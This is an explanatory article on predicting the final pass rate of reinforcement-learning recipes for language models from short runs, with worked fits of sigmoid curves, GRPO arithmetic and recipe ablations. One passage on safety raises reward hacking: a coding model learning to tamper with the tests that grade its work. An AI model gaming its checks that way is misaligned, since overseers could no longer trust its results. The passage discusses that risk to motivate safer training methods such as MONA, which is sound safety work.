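# Predicting the asymptotic performance of reinforcement learning recipes from small-compute runs

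## Why developers try to forecast long reinforcement learning runs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by scoring its attempts at a task and changing the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, RL follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. RL uses tasks whose results can be scored, such as mathematics problems, programming exercises and, increasingly, long jobs like repairing a software project.

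The RL stage has become expensive, and developers have not settled on one way to run it. A developer who compares methods in short, cheap runs may pick one that learns fast and then stalls, but comparing them at full length means paying for several of the most expensive runs. Forecasting might avoid both problems. The developer runs each candidate briefly, fits a curve to its progress, and uses the curve to estimate the performance a long run would reach.

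### From a scored answer to a changed model

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers, for example, the model writes several separate attempts at each problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses every token partly at random. A checking program gives 1 to each attempt that ends in the right answer and 0 to the others. The training step then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the incorrect attempts less probable, and the process repeats with new problems.

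How hard to push each attempt is a matter for the algorithm. A widely used one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, designed to save memory. The older standard, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

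$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and gets 4 right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so in a correct solution the decisive step and a pointless detour gain equally. The same arithmetic for other groups of 16 gives these values:

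| Correct attempts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

In the last row the formula would divide zero by zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero. The model therefore learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. The largest advantages occur in lopsided groups, where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias that comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Some researchers leave the division out, but then the one correct attempt in 16 at a hard problem gets an advantage of 0.94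 instead of 3.87, and the model may most need to learn from that rare success.

GRPO also discourages large changes to the model in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction away from its value when the model generated the attempt. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. Some later methods keep clipping but drop the penalty.

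A *recipe* is the full set of choices that defines an RL run. It includes whether to divide, where to clip and whether to penalise drift, as well as the batch size, the reward, the numerical precision and the maximum length of an answer. Even small choices can matter a good deal. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO on 32 questions at a time, with 16 attempts at each, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and performance jumped. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the earlier part of the curve, because the recipe had changed.

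Developers usually measure progress in such a run by the *pass rate*, the average share of sampled answers that are correct on a set of problems. If a model solves the first problem in 4 of 16 attempts and the second in 12 of 16, its pass rate on the two problems is 50%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass rate on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

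All of this is *outcome-based* RL, in which the reward depends on the final result and reinforces every step that led to it. In *process-based* RL, individual steps earn their own rewards, which may or may not derive from outcomes. The distinction is not entirely clean. Shao and colleagues also tried a process-based version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step, but a token's advantage in that version is the sum of the scores for its own step and all later steps, so an early step can still gain from what happens later.

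### A forecast for pretraining, and none for RL

Developers have long had a forecasting tool for pretraining. The measure there is loss, which records how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen, and it falls along a smooth curve as compute grows. Such a curve is a *scaling law*. In its simplest form it is a power law,

$$L(C) = L_\infty + k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is compute, $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to small runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives a recent example from an AI company. Its researchers trained models with roughly 10²¹ to 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic). Loss on unseen research papers fell from 0.527 to 0.383 bits per byte. They fitted a curve through the points and projected it beyond the largest run.

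Pretraining loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not depend on the RL stage at all, as Anthropic's chief science officer pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the company's reasoning model o3, so a forecast from pretraining loss alone would have put GPT-4.5 ahead, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. The index scores come from differing test set-ups, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution.

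Nobody had built an equivalent law for RL, partly because RL progress is measured by pass rate, which cannot exceed 100% and often levels off well before that. A law for steadily falling loss therefore does not transfer directly. Pass rate typically rises quickly, then slowly approaches a plateau. According to *How to scale RL* (2025), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, a model often makes about 80% of its accuracy gain in the first few steps. Two recipes can look alike or rank in the wrong order during those steps, and developers mostly want to know how the recipes perform in the slower phase that follows.

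The other obstacle was that RL, unlike pretraining, had not converged on recipes that scale predictably. New algorithms appeared in separate papers, and company reports described what had worked for one model, with little evidence of whether it would still work at ten times the compute. According to Interconnects, academics in particular had fallen behind because they lacked computing power and stable training software. If a run collapses halfway, its curve can't be extended to forecast later performance.

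RL forecasts also serve a somewhat different purpose from pretraining laws. A developer uses a pretraining law to choose settings for one enormous run, such as the model size and the amount of text. An RL forecast, as Interconnects described it, mainly helps the developer decide which algorithm to run much longer on an existing model. This makes it less of a general law about language models.

### What a long run costs

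*Compute* means the computing resources that a run uses. The usual unit for RL is the GPU-hour, one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip used for most AI training. The unit is imprecise because newer chips do more arithmetic in an hour than older ones. A chip also does less arithmetic per hour in RL than in pretraining, because much of RL consists of generating text, which uses less of the chip's capacity. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumed that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak capacity and RL uses 5% to 20%.

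Two RL runs with the same total compute may use it differently. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the compute budget into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the results. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer attempts or fewer updates.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the usual reference point. DeepSeek-AI trained it on 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4.

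*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) includes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI, taken together, divided their compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2026, pretraining fell from 67% of the total to 7%, while RL and the other training that follows pretraining rose from 5% to 55%. The coding-tool company Cursor reports that 85% of the compute in its model Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL on top of an existing open model. The SemiAnalysis figures are an outsider's estimates, and neither source separates RL from other training, but the shift from pretraining to later training is hard to doubt.

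Longer tasks explain some of the growth. Lambert cited one day of a production run at Microsoft AI in which the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes. Epoch AI found that final runs account for a minority of what developers spend on compute for research and development, with the rest going to experiments and other work. Forecasts could save money on both experiments and final runs by making the experiments shorter and the choice of final run less risky.

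### The study that proposed a method

In October 2025, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues from Meta and several universities proposed a forecasting method in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for an oral presentation in 2026. The experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, roughly four times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, which ran on older hardware. Most of them trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The team described each run with an S-shaped curve of pass rate against compute, using one number for the level the curve approaches and others for how quickly it gets there.

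The first of the abstract's three claims is that recipes differ in their *ceilings*, the performance levels their fitted curves approach as compute increases. A recipe that leads at small compute can therefore fall behind at large compute.

The second claim is that many details researchers argue about have little effect on the ceiling. The abstract lists loss aggregation (how to average the training signal over tokens and answers), normalisation (such as the division in the GRPO formula), the curriculum of problems, and the off-policy algorithm (how training handles answers from a slightly outdated copy of the model). These mostly change how much compute the model needs to approach its ceiling.

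The third claim is that stable, scalable recipes follow predictable paths, so a developer can extend the curve from a smaller run. Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest of the run. Their comparison runs used at most 16,000 GPU-hours each, so a developer could screen six candidates with about as much compute as one full-length run.

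That claim applies only to stable recipes. Some of the design choices that the team tried became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, so a smooth start does not guarantee that a run will stay stable. The study also held the model and the training data fixed for each curve, so it gave no rule for dividing a compute budget between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) began to address that problem by fitting a joint law to small models. It estimated that the best share of total compute for RL was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and about 28% for one with 680 million.

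These forecasts matter for safety as well as for budgets. An outcome-based reward reinforces whatever led to a good score, including steps that a human overseer would have rejected. A coding model might learn to tamper with the tests that grade its work. Some researchers have proposed process-based alternatives, such as MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), which trains each step only on an overseer's judgement of that step. A developer considering such a method will want to know how much performance it loses compared with the usual method, or how much extra compute it needs. More compute will close the gap if the safer recipe only learns more slowly, but not if its performance ceiling is lower, and a short comparison of pass rates may not distinguish the two cases.

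Khatri and colleagues did not compare outcome-based with myopic training, though they named structured and dense rewards, which give feedback during a task as well as at its end, as a subject for future work. It remains open whether developers can predict a long run's final performance from a short one and, if they can, whether they can use the same curves to estimate how much performance a safer kind of training would sacrifice.

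## Running the short experiment and fitting the curve

Khatri and colleagues described their forecasting procedure in enough detail for others to copy, and several teams have since used modified versions of it.

### Collecting the measurements

Before RL, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on about 32 billion tokens of worked reasoning so that it could reason through a problem and give a final answer. The RL training data came from Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. In the standard set-up, each training step used 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, for a total of 768. Each attempt could use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. The run used 80 GPUs, 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the model. With 80 GPUs, 4,000 GPU-hours take about two days.

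The team set aside 1,000 of the problems at random and never trained on them. Every 100 steps, the model answered each of these problems 16 times, and the share of correct answers among the 16,000 gave one point for fitting the curve. Random variation in the answers should give each point a standard error of at most about 0.4 percentage points. The choice of problems may matter more, since another 1,000 might be easier or harder, but it shifts all the points in roughly the same way. The standard run generates 76,800 training attempts between measurements, so the test answers add about a fifth to what the model has to generate.

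The test problems have to stay out of training because a long run goes through the training set several times, and the model may start to remember answers. They should still come from the same source as the training problems, even though a developer ultimately cares about other problems. A score on an outside test depends both on how much the model has learned from its training problems and on how well that learning transfers, and one can change without the other. Pretraining researchers also use test data from the same source as the training data when they measure loss.

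Outside tests seem to give rougher curves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and fitted the same kind of curve to its scores on standard tests. The curve accounted for 98% of the variation in scores on MATH500, a mathematics test, but only 88% on the programming test LiveCodeBench and 86% on the planning test ACPBench. Held-out Polaris problems give a smoother curve, but the ceiling fitted to them applies only to problems like those in Polaris.

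### What each parameter does

The fitted curve is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where $R$ is the pass rate after compute $C$. The *starting pass rate* $R_0$ is where the curve begins, and $A$ is the ceiling. (This $A$ has nothing to do with the advantage $A_i$ in the GRPO formula.) The difference $A - R_0$ is the total gain that the recipe can ever deliver, and the fraction

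$$\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

is the share of that gain made so far. When $C$ is tiny, the ratio $C_{\text{mid}}/C$ is enormous and the share is close to zero. When $C$ is very large, the ratio vanishes and the share approaches one.

The *midpoint compute* $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the gain. Setting $C = C_{\text{mid}}$ makes the ratio 1, and 1 to any power is still 1, so

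$$R(C_{\text{mid}}) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + 1} = \frac{R_0 + A}{2}$$

whatever the value of $B$. Because compute enters the formula only through the ratio, doubling $C_{\text{mid}}$ while leaving the other parameters alone means that every level of performance takes twice as much compute.

The *efficiency exponent* $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint. The ten large-scale fits that Khatri and colleagues list have exponents between 1.09 and 2.44. The share of the gain for three values in or near that range is as follows:

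| Compute, as a multiple of $C_{\text{mid}}$ | $B$ = 1.0 | $B$ = 1.7 | $B$ = 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 24% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 76% | 84% |
| 4 | 80% | 91% | 97% |
| 10 | 91% | 98% | over 99% |

A run must multiply its compute by $81^{1/B}$ to go from 10% of the gain to 90%, which is a factor of 81 when $B$ is 1 and 9 when $B$ is 2. Khatri and colleagues treat a larger $B$ as greater efficiency, but this is right only beyond the midpoint. If two recipes have the same midpoint and ceiling, the one with the larger $B$ is behind until it reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, as the upper rows of the table show, so $B$ should be read together with $C_{\text{mid}}$.

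With compute on a logarithmic axis, the formula becomes the ordinary logistic curve, an S shape that rises slowly, speeds up and levels off. Khatri and colleagues needed a curve that levels off, as pass rate does, and chose this one because it fitted the data. Cheng and colleagues later derived it from a simplified model in which RL makes a language model more likely to choose solution strategies that work. The curve approximates the simplified model over a limited range of compute.

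### The power law at high compute

Far beyond the midpoint the curve turns into something more familiar. Write $x$ for $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$, which is small when $C$ is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$. Since $1/(1+x) = 1 - x + x^2 - \dots$, and the square of a small number is smaller still,

$$R(C) \approx R_0 + (A - R_0)(1 - x) = A - \frac{D}{C^{B}}, \qquad D = (A - R_0)\,C_{\text{mid}}^{B}$$

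Pass rate rises towards $A$ in the same way that loss falls towards $L_\infty$ in the pretraining law. When $B$ is 1.7, each doubling of compute removes about 69% of the remaining gap to $A$.

A developer could therefore skip the sigmoid and fit the power law directly. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a power law relating performance to training resources in models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Other researchers fit a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and that line has no ceiling.

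Khatri and colleagues compared the power law with the sigmoid on their 100,000-GPU-hour run, whose pass rate levelled off near 0.65. They fitted each curve over two *fitting windows*, the ranges of compute whose measurements go into a fit. With a window from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. With a window from 5,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted 0.74. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 with both windows.

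The run lasted 7,400 steps, with a measurement every 100. If it kept an even pace, those two windows differ by only the two or three measurements taken between 1,500 and 5,000 GPU-hours. Leaving them out changed the power law's ceiling by 26 percentage points.

This is probably because the longer window begins while the pass rate is still rising slowly, at about a seventh of the sigmoid's fitted midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours. A power law is steepest at the lowest compute and falls below zero as compute shrinks. To fit points that rise gradually, it needs a small exponent, and a curve with a small exponent is still climbing where the data end, which raises its estimated ceiling. The power law recovered the right ceiling only from windows well past the midpoint, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, and a developer who waits that long loses most of the benefit of forecasting.

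The team also had a practical objection to fitting a power law. It holds only above some threshold, so they would have had to discard early measurements, and even their longest run produced only about 75 measurements.

The comparison is persuasive but narrow, since the figures come from a single run of a stable recipe. The search for the sigmoid's ceiling also stopped at 0.80, so it could not have returned 1.0. But the fitted ceiling of 0.645 is well inside the search range, so the limit did not determine it.

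### Dropping the first measurements

The pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly during roughly the first pass through the training problems, which takes about 1,000 steps or 1,500 GPU-hours in most of the runs. It follows the sigmoid only after that. Pretraining loss similarly drops sharply before its steady decline. A single sigmoid cannot fit both phases, and including the early points in the fit would distort the later part of the curve, which matters for the forecast.

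Khatri and colleagues therefore start the fitting window at about 1,500 GPU-hours, a cut-off they chose by trial and error. Later cut-offs left too few points, and earlier ones let in noise, especially from less stable recipes, whose performance sometimes levels off early in training and then starts changing again.

For stable recipes the cut-off seems to matter little. On the 100,000-hour run these windows gave nearly the same curve:

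| Fitting window (GPU-hours) | $B$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50,000 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 1.67 | 0.645 |
| 0 to 100,000 | 1.56 | 0.655 |

The agreement between the first two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first 1,500 GPU-hours of this run contained only about one measurement. The run used a batch size of 2,048 instead of 768, and each step took about 13.5 GPU-hours. A standard run has about ten measurements in that period, so a poor choice of cutoff could distort the fit more. However, Khatri and colleagues report similar results with and without the early period for their other stable runs.

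The number 1,500 may not suit another set-up, which is a reason to look at the curve before reusing it. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) used the same equation for a model that learns to prove theorems partly by practising on problems it invents. The paper measured compute as the number of attempts generated, and the score as the share of 3,323 training problems solved at least once so far. The team saw the same unrepresentative burst of early progress and dropped all data from before 100,000 attempts, which covers the first few rounds of training.

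### Finding the best curve

Once the window is chosen, $A$, $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ are usually estimated by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the measured pass rates and the curve. Estimating all three at once is difficult because a change in one can offset a change in another. Over a short window, a curve with a high ceiling and a late midpoint can look much like one with a lower ceiling and an earlier midpoint.

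Khatri and colleagues get round this with a grid:

1. List candidate ceilings from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, which makes 71 values.
2. List 100 evenly spaced candidate midpoints from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours.
3. For each of the 7,100 pairs, find the $B$ that gives the smallest sum of squares. The team used `curve_fit`, a standard routine in the Python library SciPy.
4. Keep the pair, with its $B$, that has the smallest sum of all.

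Each search now has one unknown, and the starting guess did not affect the results, but the developer must choose sensible limits for the grid. A best ceiling of exactly 0.800 would mean only that the search had reached the edge of the grid, and a model that already solves 85% of the problems requires a different grid.

Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem in another way. They fixed $R_0$ at the score of the model before RL. If $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ are also held fixed, the equation is a straight-line relation between $A$ and the pass rate, and the best ceiling follows from a formula:

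$$A = R_0 + \frac{\sum_j q_j\,(R_j - R_0)}{\sum_j q_j^2}$$

Here $R_j$ is the $j$-th measurement and $q_j$ is the share of the gain that the curve assigns to it. Any result below 0 is set to 0, and any result above 1 is set to 1. The team searched for the remaining two numbers with the Nelder–Mead method, which compares the error at a few trial points and repeatedly replaces the worst one. They ran the search from many starting points and kept the best fit.

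Cheng and colleagues set very wide limits on the midpoint, which makes it easy to see when the data cannot support a fit. For the model trained on mathematics and tested on LiveCodeBench, the best curve had a ceiling of 1.0, the highest value allowed, and a midpoint above one million GPU-hours. In training steps, the midpoint was about 20,000, although the fit had used only 200 steps. Scores had risen without clearly levelling off, so almost any distant ceiling would have fitted them. They rightly treated that midpoint as poorly determined. A grid with tighter limits could have returned an ordinary-looking midpoint from the same data.

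The choice of $R_0$ also affects what the other parameters mean. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* fixed $R_0$ at the first observed solve rate, dropped the early data and re-centred the rest, so the curve described only the gain made since the cut-off. Its midpoint is not comparable with one measured from the start of training, even though the equation is the same.

### A forecast worked through

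The published parameters for the run with a batch size of 2,048 are $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,909 GPU-hours, $B$ = 1.70 and $A$ = 0.645. At 4,000 GPU-hours the ratio $C_{\text{mid}}/C$ is 2.727. Raised to the power 1.70 it becomes 5.50, and the share of the gain is 1/(1 + 5.50), or 15.4%. The same calculation at other points gives this table, with the power-law approximation for comparison:

| Compute (GPU-hours) | $(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B$ | Share of the gain | Share by the power-law approximation |
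|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5.50 | 15.4% | −450% |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 46.3% | −16% |
| 50,000 | 0.075 | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.023 | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The approximation is excellent at the high end and absurd below the midpoint.

To convert a share into a pass rate, the developer also needs the starting value, $R_0$. If $R_0$ were 0.35, for example, the total gain would be 0.645 − 0.35 = 0.295. The forecast pass rate would then be 0.35 + 0.930 × 0.295 = 0.624 at 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.638 at 100,000, an increase of 1.4 percentage points.

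The equation can also be solved for compute. A run reaches a share $s$ of its gain at

$$C = C_{\text{mid}} \left( \frac{s}{1 - s} \right)^{1/B}$$

This recipe needs about 39,700 GPU-hours to reach 90% of the gain, 61,700 to reach 95% and 163,000 to reach 99%. A developer can use these figures to decide when to stop training.

The table also shows that the team's best-known forecast covered less than 5% of the fitted gain, because the model had already made 93% of that gain by 50,000 hours, where the forecast began. At 4,000 hours, where a developer would much rather stop, the model had made about 15% of the gain and most of the curve's bend was still ahead.

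### Noisy and unstable runs

Least squares fitting squares the differences, so one bad measurement can pull the whole curve towards itself. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a version of the fit that is less sensitive to bad measurements in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. To find out how much a model should learn from worked solutions before RL begins, they started RL from many different checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) and estimated a ceiling for each.

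Their equation is the same sigmoid with an added offset, and it measures compute in exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ arithmetic operations). The curve starts at the checkpoint's measured score plus the offset, which is zero or more and allows for a jump when training switches to RL. Only 3 of the 33 fits they list needed the offset, and the largest offset was 4.4 points.

The first stage of the procedure removes gross outliers. It fits a curve and takes the residual $r_i$ of each measurement, meaning the measured score minus the fitted one. It then finds the median residual $\tilde r$ and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the residuals from $\tilde r$. Each point gets the score

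$$M_i = \frac{0.6745\,(r_i - \tilde r)}{\text{MAD}}$$

and the procedure discards the point if $M_i$ is above a threshold or below its negative. The factor 0.6745 puts the score on the scale of standard deviations when errors follow a normal distribution. If the median residual is zero, the MAD is 0.5 points and the threshold is 2.5, any measurement more than 1.85 points from the curve goes. An ordinary standard deviation would work less well here, because a single wild measurement inflates it and so helps to hide itself. The procedure then refits and checks again.

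The second stage, which the team used in 17 of the 33 fits, is least trimmed squares. It minimises the sum of the smallest 75% or 85% of the squared residuals. With 40 measurements and a setting of 75%, it fits a curve, ranks the points by their distance from it, and refits to the closest 30. It repeats the ranking and refitting until the parameters stop changing.

Ding and colleagues fitted about 71% of the data points on average and used the rest to test the forecasts, which missed by about 0.86 points. The fitted ceilings look plausible, but some of the exponents, which range from 0.3 to 11.2, do not. With an exponent of 11.2, a run needs only 22% more compute to go from its midpoint to 90% of its gain, so the curve is practically a step. With an exponent of 0.3, reaching 90% takes about 1,500 times the midpoint compute, so no developer would ever see the fitted ceiling. Removing outliers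 does not help when the remaining data points contain too little information about the curve's shape.

The method also leaves much to the analyst's judgement. The outlier threshold was 2.5 in most fits but 3 or 4 in others, and the trimming varied too. A developer comparing recipes should choose both settings beforehand, because the choice of which points to drop may determine which recipe appears better. Trimming can also hide a failing RL run. A late fall in pass rate may be the start of a real collapse, and if the fit can exclude a quarter of the points, it could leave out that fall and produce a healthy ceiling.

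Some runs were too erratic to fit with a sigmoid. For these, Ding and colleagues used as the ceiling the highest score observed, either within the compute budget or before the run collapsed. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a table, but an observed peak and a fitted ceiling are different quantities. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate a recipe's performance, while using an observed score leaves out any gains the run might have made with more compute. These errors have opposite effects and may not cancel.

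## Finding which choices raise the ceiling and which only speed up learning

A fitted curve describes a whole recipe, so it does not show which of the recipe's choices set the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues tried to find out by changing one choice at a time, first making single changes to a plain baseline and later removing single components from a finished recipe. Several of the changes to the baseline raised the ceiling, but removing a component from the finished recipe almost never lowered it.

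### Three stages of runs

The baseline was a form of GRPO without the penalty for drifting from a reference model. It used the clipping limits from DAPO (decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation), a variant of GRPO that lets a token's probability rise further than it may fall. To limit the length of answers, the training software interrupted long reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens and inserted an instruction to give the final answer.

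First-stage runs used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, because some recipes became unstable after that. In the baseline, more than 10% of attempts eventually hit the length limit before finishing, which left fewer usable attempts in each batch. When a change kept training stable, the team extended the run to about 6,000 GPU-hours with more precise arithmetic and 7,000 with the best loss function. They kept the option with the higher ceiling, or the more efficient one when the ceilings were similar.

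The second stage started from the combined recipe, ScaleRL. In each *leave-one-out run*, the team reset one choice to its default and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours, fitting the curve to the first 8,000 and checking the forecast against the rest. (One line in the paper's appendix gives 1,600 GPU-hours, but this looks like a missing zero because the rest of the paper gives 16,000.) The third stage used large runs of 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours.

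The ceilings from the second stage, which uses leave-one-out runs, are more trustworthy than those from the first. ScaleRL's fitted curve has a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours, an exponent of 1.92 and a ceiling of 0.610. A model on that curve makes about 70% of its total gain by 4,000 GPU-hours, 90% by 8,000 and 97% by 16,000. A leave-one-out run therefore gets close enough to its ceiling for the team to see it in the data. A first-stage run stops well short of its ceiling, and its fit uses only about 17 measurements, starting at 1,500 GPU-hours.

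### The loss and the tokens it leaves out

The GPUs that generate attempts and the GPUs that train the model hold slightly different copies of it, because training moves on while the generators are still writing. To allow for this, the loss compares the two copies token by token:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_{i,t})}$$

The numerator is the probability the copy being trained assigns to token $t$ of attempt $i$, and the denominator is the probability the copy that generated the attempt assigned to it. A ratio of 1.5 means the token has become 50% more likely.

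DAPO clips this ratio, as GRPO does. Once a token in a successful attempt has a ratio above $1 + \epsilon_{\max}$, it stops contributing to the update. With $\epsilon_{\max}$ at 0.26, a token that began with a probability of 2% drops out when it passes 2.52%. A token that began at 90% cannot drop out, because its ratio cannot exceed 1.11. The upper limit therefore affects mostly rare tokens, some of which matter a great deal. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes how researchers at MiniMax saw this happen to words such as "wait", which a model uses when it starts to reconsider its reasoning. These words were rare at first, became much more likely after one update, and then dropped out of later updates on the same batch.

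MiniMax's remedy was CISPO (clipped importance-sampling-weight policy optimisation), which trains the model to maximise

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \text{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\, \epsilon_{\max})\big)\,\hat{A}_i\,\log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_{i,t})\right]$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of attempt $i$, $T$ is the total number of tokens in the $G$ attempts at a problem, and $\hat{A}_i$ is the attempt's advantage. The "stop gradient" operator, sg, treats the ratio as a fixed number during the update, so the ratio serves only as a weight on each token, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ caps that weight. If the cap is 5, a token that has become six times as likely still contributes to the update with a weight of 5, whereas under DAPO the same token in a successful attempt would contribute nothing.

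GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation), from Alibaba's Qwen team, instead computes one ratio for the whole attempt. Wolfe explains that this ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps long and short attempts comparable. A single volatile token therefore has little influence, and GSPO keeps or clips all the tokens of an attempt together.

CISPO and GSPO both had much higher fitted ceilings than DAPO in the first stage, and CISPO was slightly ahead late in training. DAPO was also very sensitive to its clipping limit. Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 0.530 with a limit of 0.26 and only 0.480 with 0.27. That drop is large for such a small change, so it may be partly noise in a short fit, but they also found that the ceiling generally rose with the limit up to an optimum and then fell. CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

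GSPO was also robust once the team found the right order of magnitude for its limit, but several of its runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from a saved copy worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger one, so the team chose CISPO.

### Rounding errors in the output layer

Generators and trainers also run different software, each tuned for its own job, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their copies of the model are identical. The ratio $\rho$ then moves away from 1 without any update to the model.

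MiniMax had found that this mismatch was especially large at the output layer, which gives every possible next token a score. This arithmetic is often done with 16-bit numbers, which round coarsely. In the common bfloat16 format, a score between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. If the two programs round the same score to neighbouring steps, the probability of an unlikely token differs by a factor of $e^{0.125}$, or about 13%, which is about half of the increase DAPO allows before it drops a token.

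The fix, computing the output layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues mention it as an exception to their usual finding that the better option improved both the ceiling and efficiency.

### Generating and training at the same time

Reinforcement learning runs usually alternate between generating answers and training on them. In the version tested, called PPO-off-policy-8, the generators answer 384 problems and the trainers then make eight updates with 48 problems each. By the eighth update, the answers come from a copy of the model that is seven updates old, which makes the training "off-policy". GPUs also sit idle while the slowest answers finish.

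PipelineRL keeps the generators working constantly. Whenever the trainers finish an update, they send the new parameters to the generators, which switch to them mid-answer, so a single answer may come from more than one version of the model. The trainers pause if they get too many updates ahead of the generators. Limits of four and eight updates worked equally well, and the team chose eight. According to Interconnects, updating this way and starting new problems as soon as capacity is free together more than quadruple the throughput of standard systems.

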